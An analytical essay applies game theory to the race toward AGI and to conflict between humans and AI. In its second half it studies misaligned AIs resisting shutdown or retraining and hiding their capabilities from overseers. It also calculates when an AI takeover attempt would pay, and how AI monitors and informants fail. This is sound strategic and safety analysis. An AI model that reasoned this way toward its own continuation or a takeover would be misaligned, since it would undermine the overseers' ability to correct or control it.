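*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risks. One country will get AGI first and receive A, while the other receives B for adopting the technology later. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, below ½. If at least one accelerates, each country loses c, which covers dangers such as new weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the AGI and war between great powers.

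| Your expected payoff | Other keeps to baseline | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **You accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating improves your chance of being first. The improvement is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs you c. The game changes when the two are equal:

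(0.5 − x)(A − B) = c

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, this happens at c = 1.6.

| Shared cost c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |

If the other country accelerates, you lose c whatever you do, so your choice affects only the prize, and accelerating is better by 1.6 however large c is. Abraham and colleagues therefore find that in every version of their game, a country that believes its rival will accelerate will want to accelerate too.

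A bigger prize moves the switch point. If being first is worth 100 instead of 10, c has to exceed 19.6 before restraint becomes an equilibrium. If coming second is better because latecomers can copy the leader cheaply, accelerating is never worthwhile.

The model also assumes that both countries see the same danger. Suppose one believes c is 1 and the other believes it is 3. The less worried country accelerates whatever the other does, and if the more worried country knows this, it accelerates too. Mutual restraint therefore requires both countries to take the danger seriously and to know that the other does.

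### The option not to build

Somebody always builds AGI in that model, so restraint only means going more slowly. Suppose instead that both sides can refrain from building it, and that each gets 0 if they both do. If AGI is built, it is catastrophic with probability p, and both sides then get D, a large negative number. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L, which is lower than W and may be far below 0.

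If the other side refrains, building alone is worth

(1 − p)W − p|D|

on average. This falls below 0, and refraining becomes the better choice, when p is greater than

W / (W + |D|)

The threshold is 50 percent for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, 10 percent if they think it would be nine times as bad, and 1 percent if they think it would be 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. Below it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as both sides would rather have no AGI than a race. They might prefer the race if losing isn't very bad, and the game is then a deadlock. With W = 10, L = −2 and D = −90, this happens when p is below about 4 percent.

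The value of losing, L, doesn't appear in the threshold, because a side whose rival refrains can't lose. Many arguments for racing are based on how terrible it would be for the other side to build AGI first, but that is a good reason to race only if the other side is racing too.

### When the danger cancels

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race that is already under way. Two players watch the value of AGI, V, change over time, and each decides when to deploy. Deployment costs I. In the winner-takes-all version, the first to deploy gets V if the AGI is safe and the other gets nothing. Both lose |D| if it is catastrophic. In the notation used above:

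- Deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − p|D| − I.
- Being second is worth −p|D|.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, p|D|, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Deploying first is therefore better than being second whenever V is above I/(1 − p). With I = 10 and p = 0.2, that threshold is 12.5, whether each player would lose 100 or a million in a catastrophe.

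Deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + p|D|)/(1 − p), which is 37.5 if |D| is 100. Tan calls the range of V between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". At V = 25, for example, a player expects to lose 10 by deploying and 20 by letting the other deploy.

A worse catastrophe makes this region wider. If |D| doubles to 200, the break-even value rises to 62.5, but the trigger stays at 12.5. (Tan's formula for the width has its sign reversed, an error that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

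Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that holds back from a first strike survives if its rival also holds back, so waiting has a payoff of about 0, and a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. In his AGI race, a player who waits is still exposed to the rival's AGI.

### The missing payoff

Tan's players compare deploying with being second, but never with an outcome in which neither deploys. Tan's model fits into the same table as the others if that outcome is worth 0, |D| = 100, and, when both players rush, each is equally likely to deploy first and only the first incurs I.

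| Value of AGI, V | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −22 | 0 | −21 | −20 | Restraint is dominant |
| 25 | −10 | 0 | −15 | −20 | Stag hunt |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | −5 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70 | 26 | 0 | 3 | −20 | Deadlock |

The suicide region is where the game is a stag hunt. If deployment costs nothing, the region's upper edge is V/(V + |D|), which is the threshold W/(W + |D|) with V in place of W. Doubling |D| to 200 turns the third row from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues describe this change as making cooperation possible, and Tan describes it as widening the range in which players deploy at a loss. Both are correct, because a stag hunt has one equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which both deploy.

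Tan explains the difference by saying that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, while he takes the rival's acceleration as the default. That default may fairly describe a race in which nobody expects an agreement. But because he assumes the rival will accelerate, his model can't be evidence that an agreement would fail.

He nevertheless concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, and that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. In the table above, when V = 50 and |D| = 100, each player would break a pause. A disaster that convinced both players that |D| was 200 would make the pause stable, but they would still need some reason to expect each other to comply.

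His pessimism is more justified if AGI keeps getting more valuable. A pause that is stable when V is 25 becomes unstable if V rises to 50 and the danger doesn't grow. The payoff of 0 for mutual restraint is also too high if the players are only pausing until next month.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) derives whether restraint is possible instead of assuming an answer. Firms in this model can race or keep to a slower pace, and each observes the other's speed only after a delay. It is always an equilibrium for both to race. Whether it is also an equilibrium for both to keep to the slower pace depends on the level of risk. At low risk it never is, at intermediate risk it is only if firms discover cheating quickly enough, and at high risk it always is, however long the delay.

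### When the danger doesn't cancel

The shared loss c drops out of a country's decision only if the country's own choice has no effect on it. Abraham and colleagues subtract c from both countries' payoffs even when the country that got AGI first kept to the safer pace. If c applies only when an accelerating country wins, a careful country has a chance of preventing the catastrophe by winning. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium at about c = 2.3. Above about c = 5.3, restraint is dominant, so a country would hold back even if its rival were racing.

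*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of this kind that also allows the two sides to be unequal. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, a racer's AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a side triples its odds of winning if it races and the other doesn't. A frontrunner with a 90 percent chance of winning would hold back against a racing rival if a catastrophe were worth −0.8 or less. If the sides were evenly matched, each would do so only if a catastrophe were worth −8 or less.

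The laggard is harder to deter. Even if the frontrunner held back, a laggard with a 10 percent chance of winning would race unless the loss from a catastrophe were at least 5. A frontrunner's willingness to pause is therefore weak evidence that its rival would pause too.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a developer who races puts only its own payoff at risk. If both developers are safe, each gets 59, while a lone racer gets 121.6 unless a disaster wipes out its payoff. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is below about 52 percent. Between 52 and 92 percent, mutual safety is also an equilibrium, and above 92 percent it is the only one.

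A second racer might also add to the danger, a possibility Abraham and colleagues list among the ways to extend their model. Suppose one accelerating country creates a shared cost of 1 and two create a cost of 3. The payoffs become T = 6.6, R = 6, S = 3.4 and P = 3, which turns the game into chicken. Each country would still prefer to race if the other held back, but would hold back if it were sure the other would race.

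The danger can also push players to race. Tan considers a developer who believes its own AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30 percent chance. If |D| is 100, going first reduces the expected loss by 10, which exactly covers the cost of deployment, so the developer would rather deploy an AGI worth almost nothing than let the rival go first. The worse the developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger this "saviour premium" becomes. If two developers each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, but both have this motive.

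In Tan's formula, the chance that an AGI is safe rises as developers spend longer on safety research, but he compares leading and following at the same moment. In the example with V = 25, deploying now has an expected value of −10. If the rival won't be ready until research has cut the risk to 5 percent, being second is worth −5, so waiting is better. Tan accepts a version of this point when he discusses inspections. He thinks a leader could take its time if it knew its rival was far behind, but a laggard that learned the leader was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

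### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the decision-makers think the danger is below the threshold but would still prefer mutual restraint to a race. They might think a catastrophe is very unlikely or the prize is enormous, or they may count only their own side's losses. In Tan's example, deploying alone benefits the deployer once V is above 37.5, but the two players together gain only if V is above 62.5, because a catastrophe hurts both.

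Between those values, rational players deploy even if each expects the other to wait. Trust can't solve this, so the payoffs have to change. Tan proposes that anyone who deploys an AGI without an independent safety certificate should forfeit money posted in advance. In his formula, this is an extra cost that only the deployer pays if the AGI is unsafe. A cost equal to |D| would stop a player from deploying at an expected loss to itself, and 2|D| would raise the trigger to 62.5. He acknowledges that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller sums would still raise the trigger.

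His other proposal is to share the prize. In the example, giving the second player 40 percent of the AGI's value would also raise the trigger to 62.5.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an enormous prize can't come with only a small danger. Advocates of a race to superintelligence assume that it would overcome any rival's armed forces, including its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of a system that powerful would threaten its own makers' survival. They also argue that it could provide such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when losing control is most likely. In the RAND model, this means A and c should rise together.

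They add two other dangers of racing. A rival might attack the project before its completion, and the few people who controlled a superintelligence could overthrow their own country's democracy. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. (The payoff table they print gives a lone racer 0 and its victim 2, which would make restraint dominant. The two numbers seem to have changed places.)

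This argument starts from the advocates' own assumptions, so it is a strong reply to someone who believes in a decisive military advantage but a weaker one to someone who expects AGI to bring large commercial gains and only moderate risks.

Katzke and Futerman also show why concern about extinction may not stop a state from building superintelligence. In their example, the United States believes that building it has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it builds. But the same reasoning favours holding back if an agreement with inspections can reduce China's chance of building superintelligence to less than 10 percent.

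The example treats the 20 percent as fixed, whatever the United States does. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the American project creates part of the danger that seems to justify it.

### What developers say they want

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They say each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down together.

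In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He had become more worried because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to its task. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

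These statements suggest that developers think slowing down alone is worse than racing along with everyone else (P above S), and that slowing down together is better than racing together (R above P). Both rankings hold in a prisoner's dilemma and in a stag hunt. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know what a company would do if it were sure that the others had slowed down. Calls for coordination don't reveal this, because a company that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to sign an agreement.

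Another reason for caution, from Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. A company in the lead may gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order. Support from Altman and Musk is harder to explain this way, although a company that is behind might hope to catch up while the leader keeps its promise to slow down.

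Actions that a company planning to cheat would have reason to avoid are better evidence. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access without waiting for other companies. He considers this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also mentions embedded evaluators as a way for firms to learn about each other's progress. A company that planned to race in secret would have good reason to keep such evaluators out. But the commitment covered only access for evaluators, and the slowdown itself still depended on coordination.

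The answer also depends on what counts as restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. So he seems to prefer a joint slowdown, but not a joint halt, to an unrestrained race. A model whose only alternative to racing is a halt would misrepresent his position.

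The slowdown he wants would also preserve the American lead, and he would keep the export controls on China. Beijing might like that arrangement much less than mutual restraint between equals. American developers could therefore have the payoffs of a stag hunt among themselves while the proposed bargain remained unattractive to China.

### What governments seem to want

The US government's ranking seems to differ from the one company leaders describe. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. Later that month, he and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms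 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

This fits a government that thinks the shared harm would be small, which makes the game more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. It also fits a government that expects China to race and sees no point in slowing down alone. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it accepts that some dangers are shared.

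There is less evidence about China's ranking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, Tan's assumption that the rival is racing anyway may be wrong about China, and an American decision to race could lead China to start racing too.

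## Who counts as a player: models of conflict between humans and AI

In the race models, AGI is a prize or a danger, and only companies and states make decisions. In other models, the AI is a player that can resist shutdown or try to take control from people. These models mostly have two players, "humans" and "AIs", and their results depend partly on whether either side would act as a single player.

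### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) present what they believe is the first formal game between humans and AGIs. The AIs in their game are misaligned, can reason strategically and are roughly as capable as people, so they could either win or lose a war against humanity.

Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that stops the AIs from pursuing their goals, including shutting them down or retraining them. An AI attack is anything that could stop humans from pursuing theirs. The AIs' payoff is listed first.

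| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy for both humans and AI, meaning that each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. A side that wins takes everything the war hasn't destroyed, and a side that is unprepared for an attack does worst. Salib and Goldstein think current law helps to create these payoffs. An AI is its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain one that pursues the wrong goals, and the state will support the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Legal penalties won't deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

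They accept that the game could instead be a stag hunt or chicken. They use the prisoner's dilemma because it is a common model of conflict without law and the hardest of the three to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test for a remedy, but it isn't evidence that humans and AIs will have these payoffs.

Salib and Goldstein also use "attack" for very different acts. Companies routinely retrain faulty software, but Salib and Goldstein model every attack as an attempt to disable the other side permanently, reasoning that a limited attack would leave the enemy able to hit back.

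They do consider a milder move, in which the law protects AIs from deletion and forced changes to their goals, but companies can still make them work. An AI then gets 1500 for obeying and 1000 for rebelling, so it obeys, and its human owners get 3500. This peace is fragile. If being the only side to attack is worth 3999 instead of 5000, humans can't give the AI the 1000 it needs without falling below the 3000 they would get by leaving it alone.

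Theorists of war often treat a state as a single player, and Salib and Goldstein similarly model humans as one player and AIs as another. They say AIs might really act as one player. The first AGI might run as millions of copies with identical goals, and copies that could coordinate would behave like one decision-maker. The first AGI might also draw investment away from any others. The argument about copies is plausible, but the one about investment is harder to believe because several companies and at least two states have reasons to want their own AGI. Salib and Goldstein offer no similar defence of treating humans as one player.

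### Trade as a way out

A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make small, ordinary contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it.

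In one example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5000 | Over 5000 each |

This is a stag hunt, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AIs can fight, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

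The figure of 1,667 holds only if a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would only increase the number of trades needed, which is true only if the players are very patient. If each trade is worth 1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 300. For any number of trades to be enough, the discount has to be below 0.06 percent per trade, which might be realistic if trades are very frequent.

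### An AI that expects shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, starts from the choice facing one AI. It earns 1 for every step of time in which it is running. At each step, humans shut it down for good with probability p. The AI multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor, γ, so with γ = 0.99 a reward loses 1 percent of its value for every step of delay. Cooperating is then worth

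1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If the AI takes over, it loses the current step's reward and pays a cost, C, but nobody can shut it down afterwards. That is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth 50.25 to the AI and taking over is worth 99 − C, where C is the utility the AI loses by taking over. The AI therefore takes over if C is less than 48.75.

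Saklakov then adds a human player, who can trust the AI or shut it down first. He states a theorem that there is no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing, on balance, by taking over. This doesn't mean that the takeover itself has to be free. In the example, the AI could pay 40 for it and still come out ahead. Humans would like to trust an AI that cooperates, but they can see that this one would exploit their trust, so they shut it down. If a takeover would leave the AI worse off, trust and cooperation are an equilibrium. (If it would leave the AI exactly as well off, peace is strictly speaking still a Nash equilibrium, because the AI gains nothing by fighting, but it would be a very fragile one.)

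The 99 depends on Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, that failure is worth zero, and that trying has no other downside. An attempt is then worth 99q, and the AI should make it only if q is above 50.25/99, about 51 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the shutdown risk.

| Shutdown risk per step | Value of cooperating | Chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile |
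|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | Above 9% |
| 1% | 50.25 | Above 51% |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | Above 92% |
| None | 100 | No attempt is worthwhile |

An AI that expects humans to shut it down soon has little to lose, so attacking is worthwhile even with a poor chance of winning. One that expects to run for a long time should attack only if it is nearly sure to win.

The last row also creates a problem for the theorem. Saklakov keeps the shutdown risk fixed, even when humans choose to trust the AI. If trusting it meant never shutting it down, cooperating would be worth 100, and peace would be an equilibrium even if a takeover carried no penalty and was certain to work. He mentions that the AI's incentive could depend on what it expects humans to do, but leaves this out of the model.

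A promise never to shut an AI down would still be a dangerous remedy. Saklakov's AI gains only safety from a takeover. If control of humanity's resources also raised its reward by slightly more than 1 percent, a takeover that was certain to succeed and involved no losses would be worth more than 100, and the AI would betray even people who trusted it completely. Salib and Goldstein include a gain like this when they give a lone attacker a payoff of 5000 instead of 3000.

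### More than one AI

An AI planning a takeover may have to account for the risk that other AIs will report it to humans. Suppose seven other AIs know about the plan, each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, and the plan will work if none of them does. The takeover then succeeds 48 percent of the time, which is too low to justify an attempt when the shutdown risk is 1 percent. When the shutdown risk is 0.1 percent, even one possible informant makes the chance of success too low, because it falls to 90 percent and the attempt requires 92.

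But the seven may not be independent. If they are copies of one model, they may all make the same decision, and the chance of success would stay at 90 percent no matter how many there were. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein recommends building AIs with a wide range of designs for a similar reason. He borrows Schelling's example of a mob of twenty facing a man with six bullets. The mob could overpower him only if its members coordinated, which AIs that think in very different ways might find hard.

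AIs that report other AIs also have to remain trustworthy. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population in which aligned AIs leave some of their resources to humans and misaligned ones keep everything. AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep, so the misaligned ones spread unless monitors catch and penalise them. If the monitors come from the same population, monitoring becomes less effective as misalignment spreads.

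Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 30 percent of their resources. When misalignment is rare, monitors catch 80 percent of misaligned AIs and confiscate half the resources of those they catch. Misaligned AIs then lose 40 percent on average, more than the 30 percent aligned AIs give up, so they die out. But if a quarter of the AIs are misaligned, the average penalty drops to 30 percent, and if more than a quarter are, misaligned AIs take over the population. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the group they watch.

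Competition between AIs can also make an attack more likely. Saklakov suggests that one misaligned AI might move against humans early to get ahead of another. In his example, at each step an AI faces only a 0.1 percent risk that humans will shut it down, but also a 0.9 percent risk that a rival AI will seize control and switch it off. The total risk is again about 1 percent, and the minimum chance of success that justifies an attempt falls from 92 percent to 51 percent. This assumes that a successful takeover would also remove the threat from the rival. He conjectures, but does not prove, that a single AI with a reason to seize power could draw all the others into a conflict.

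The AIs might also find ways to act together. Goldstein imagines them voting online, pooling money in digital currencies and using cyberattacks to punish those that don't cooperate. Even without a government, they could fight something like a guerrilla war. He concludes that the structure of the AI side matters less than the structure of the game. That seems too strong. The number of AIs and their willingness to inform on each other can determine whether an attack is worth trying, and Goldstein relies on this himself when he advises building varied AIs.

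### More than one human

Salib and Goldstein point out that a company that shuts down an AI gets the benefits, while most of the risk that the AI fights back falls on everyone else. Suppose replacing a misaligned AI is worth 10 to its owner but has a 1 percent chance of starting a conflict that does 5000 in harm to humanity, a tenth of which falls on the owner. The owner gains 5 on average by replacing the AI, while humanity as a whole loses 40. In a model where humanity is a single player, that player would hold back, but in reality the company would go ahead.

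A company might also make the opposite mistake and keep a dangerous AI running. Saklakov notes that some groups may want to do so for economic or strategic advantage. This would lower the risk of shutdown and weaken the AI's reason to gamble, but it could give the AI more time to prepare.

Dividing the power to shut an AI down among several authorities makes shutdown more likely, so the AI will attack at a lower chance of success, but it also makes a takeover less likely to succeed. Suppose a single authority has a 0.1 percent chance per step of shutting the AI down and a 7 percent chance of stopping a takeover. The AI needs a 92 percent chance of success to justify an attack and has a 93 percent chance, so it attacks. If there are ten independent authorities with those same chances, and the AI has to get past all of them, the shutdown risk rises to about 1 percent per step. The AI then needs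 only a 51 percent chance of success, but its actual chance falls to 48 percent, so it cooperates. If each of the ten had only a 5 percent chance of stopping it, the AI's chance would be 60 percent, and it would attack.

The ten authorities are less of an obstacle if they are rivals. Saklakov worries that competing groups might offer an AI rewards for its loyalty, which could give even a fairly well-aligned AI a reason to take sides. In Mohseni's model, rivalry also weakens humans economically. If several groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Humans have bargaining power only if someone controls something the AI needs and can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. That group could gain while everyone else became worse off.

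Humans and AIs could be on the same side of a conflict. Goldstein suggests giving AIs political and legal rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries rather than with each other. That could make a war of AIs against humans less likely, but it wouldn't stop two countries from fighting each other with loyal AIs on both sides.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two sides go to war unless a special remedy prevents it. Goldstein's own account starts from Fearon's point that both sides should normally prefer some settlement to war. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, each can expect to get 40 percent of the original total by fighting, so each should accept any larger share.

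Goldstein nevertheless thinks war between humans and AIs is unusually likely, partly because AIs may quickly become much stronger, which creates a commitment problem. He also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, since they would have no earlier wars to learn from and multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would fight. If each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent of the resources from a war, and no division can give both that much. Some people may also be so sure that AIs will always obey that they never consider bargaining with them.

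Mohseni gives another reason to expect humans to have bad information. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities even if it is aligned, as long as it values continuing to run. Under certain conditions, including a small enough downside to concealment, every highly capable AI in his model hides its abilities. Humans would then be wrong to treat concealment as proof of hostility.

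Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit once it started. He models this as a stag hunt in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, but a side that limits itself alone gets nothing. Human enemies have often shown some restraint because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. AIs may have neither, and their data centres may be inside human cities. As one remedy, he considers publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of AI computers, so that both sides know what they would lose if they attacked.

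In this account, attacking isn't a dominant strategy, unlike defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Much of the danger comes from what the two sides don't know, so better measurement of AI abilities could reduce it. But the model still has only two sides, and a settlement between one government and one group of AIs might not bind anyone else.

### A peace that leaves people worse off

Mohseni argues that humans could lose badly without a war. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for humans that could be less than they had before AI existed. They might therefore accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

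In his model, an AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only for what it gets in return. Suppose people need 20 percent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI would lose 30 percent of its output without human help, some agreement can give people that 20 percent, although an AI with enough bargaining power might still give them less. If it would lose only 10 percent, no agreement can give them 20 percent unless humans could also destroy more than another 10 percent of what the AI could produce.

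This directly challenges Salib and Goldstein, because trade keeps the peace in their game only while humans have something worthwhile to sell. They argue that humans could go on having something to sell for a long time, even if AIs become better than people at everything. For example, an AI that wants to discover prime numbers might be short of computer chips, so it would do better to pay people to maintain its servers than to spend computing power on controlling robots. They admit that the argument fails if the AI is short of something people also need, such as energy. Mohseni adds that the value of human work to the AI has to be greater than the cost of the resources people need.

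His argument depends on AIs becoming less reliant on humans, and less vulnerable to them, as they become more capable. He assumes this and doesn't derive it from the model.

### If nobody can stop the AI

Counting the players more carefully may make no difference if an AI becomes far more capable than people. Humans could do nothing with what informants told them, and ten governments would be no harder to defeat than one. Goldstein says strategic models don't apply then, any more than they apply to humans stepping on anthills. Salib and Goldstein also leave such AIs out of their game. They write that "we are dead either way" if these are the first AIs that people consider giving rights to.

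This is a serious objection, and the four models don't rule it out. But an AI would face no effective opposition only if it were far ahead of other AIs as well as humans. Several AIs of about equal capability could still obstruct each other, although they might also agree to divide the world among themselves and leave humans out.

An AI that humans can't stop also has no reason to fear them. In Saklakov's model, its shutdown risk would be zero, so cooperating would be worth 100 and a takeover at most 99. Such an AI would attack only if it wanted something humans have. Mohseni accepts that it might leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted elsewhere, but an AI with open-ended goals would have a use for their land, energy and materials. The outcome then depends almost entirely on what the AI wants, which leaves little strategic interaction to model.

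This is an argument for not building such a powerful AI, or for halting development while humans still can. It would not justify a human attack on an AI that was already that powerful, since the attack would fail.

How long the costs of war would deter AIs is disputed. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs of roughly human ability to be the main concern in the short and medium term. They also think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to ignore the costs of war, because humans on the verge of defeat could destroy the things it wanted, such as the factories that make advanced chips. But they recognise that their own proposal, which would give AIs property rights, could shorten this period, because an AI could use its wealth to become more powerful. A war that humans might have won could then come later, when they had no chance. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make the rights conditional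 on duties, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight.

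## Small changes in payoffs and the choice among several equilibria

Most payoffs in models of war and AI are guesses. Salib and Goldstein give a lone attacker a payoff of 5000 in their game between humans and AIs, but nobody has measured what such an attack would be worth. Before acting on a grim result, an analyst should therefore list every equilibrium of the game, then vary the payoffs across their plausible range and record where the recommendation changes.

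The first test is quick for a game with two players and two moves each. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium. A stag hunt has three, counting one in which the players randomise, so we learn much less from a proof that mutual attack is one of them.

### How big an error can the result survive?

Strict dominance survives small changes in the payoffs. Suppose the usual prisoner's dilemma numbers (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1) are measured values. Attacking beats holding back by 1 whatever the other side does. If each payoff could be wrong by up to 0.4, two errors could cut that margin by at most 0.8, and attacking would still be dominant. If each could be wrong by 0.6, T might really be 3.4 and R 3.6, and the game would be a stag hunt. Attacking is sure to remain dominant as long as the possible error in each payoff is less than half the smaller of the two margins, T − R and P − S.

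Some dominance arguments fail if a payoff changes even slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which T (the payoff for attacking a player who cooperates) may equal R (the payoff for mutual cooperation), and says it still seems rational to attack. But if T equals R, the slightest fall in T turns the game into a stag hunt.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies the second test to superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, varies the severity of that catastrophe and the gap between the two countries, and maps the results. In one region of the map both countries race, and in another both pause. In a third, either outcome is possible, and in the fourth the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. A stable pause is possible under more conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is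 moderate uncertainty about whether a sprint could succeed.

A map of equilibria can still omit important differences between games. The region where both countries race includes prisoner's dilemmas and other games, so the map doesn't show where both would welcome an enforced treaty.

### How much trust does restraint require?

In a stag hunt, a player should hold back if it is confident enough that the other side will too. Let q be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and attacking is worth qT + (1 − q)P. The two are equal when

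q(R − T) = (1 − q)(P − S)

and solving for q gives the required trust:

q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A player does better by holding back if it believes the other player will hold back with a probability above q*. The thresholds Schelling calculated for surprise attacks are special cases of this formula.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay, gives payoffs for a nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate, but a first strike would weaken the retaliation. Peace is worth 0, striking first −2, mutual attack −4 and being struck first −5. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the probability that the other side will hold back is more than 1/(2 + 1), or one-third. If being struck first is worth −8 instead, this threshold rises to 4/(2 + 4), or two-thirds. Both versions have the same ranking of outcomes, and mutual restraint and mutual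 attack are equilibria in both. But a government that thinks there is an even chance that the other side will hold back should hold back in the first version and attack in the second.

The formula depends on only two differences. R − T is what a player loses by attacking a rival that would have held back, and P − S is what it loses by holding back against an attack. If war becomes 100 points worse for both the victim of a surprise attack and two sides that attack together, P − S stays the same and so does the required trust. Making war worse lowers the required trust only if war also becomes worse for a side that attacks a rival holding back, or if the gap narrows between being the victim of a surprise attack and attacking at the same time as the rival.

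The same essay models the AI race, using the payoffs for winning, losing and doom described earlier. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing −1. The table shows the trust required for different estimates of how bad doom would be and how likely it is if someone builds superintelligence.

| Payoff from doom | 5% risk of doom | 12% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Racing is dominant | Racing is dominant | Racing is dominant |
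| −9 | Racing is dominant | 81% | 44% |
| −99 | 19% | 7% | 4% |

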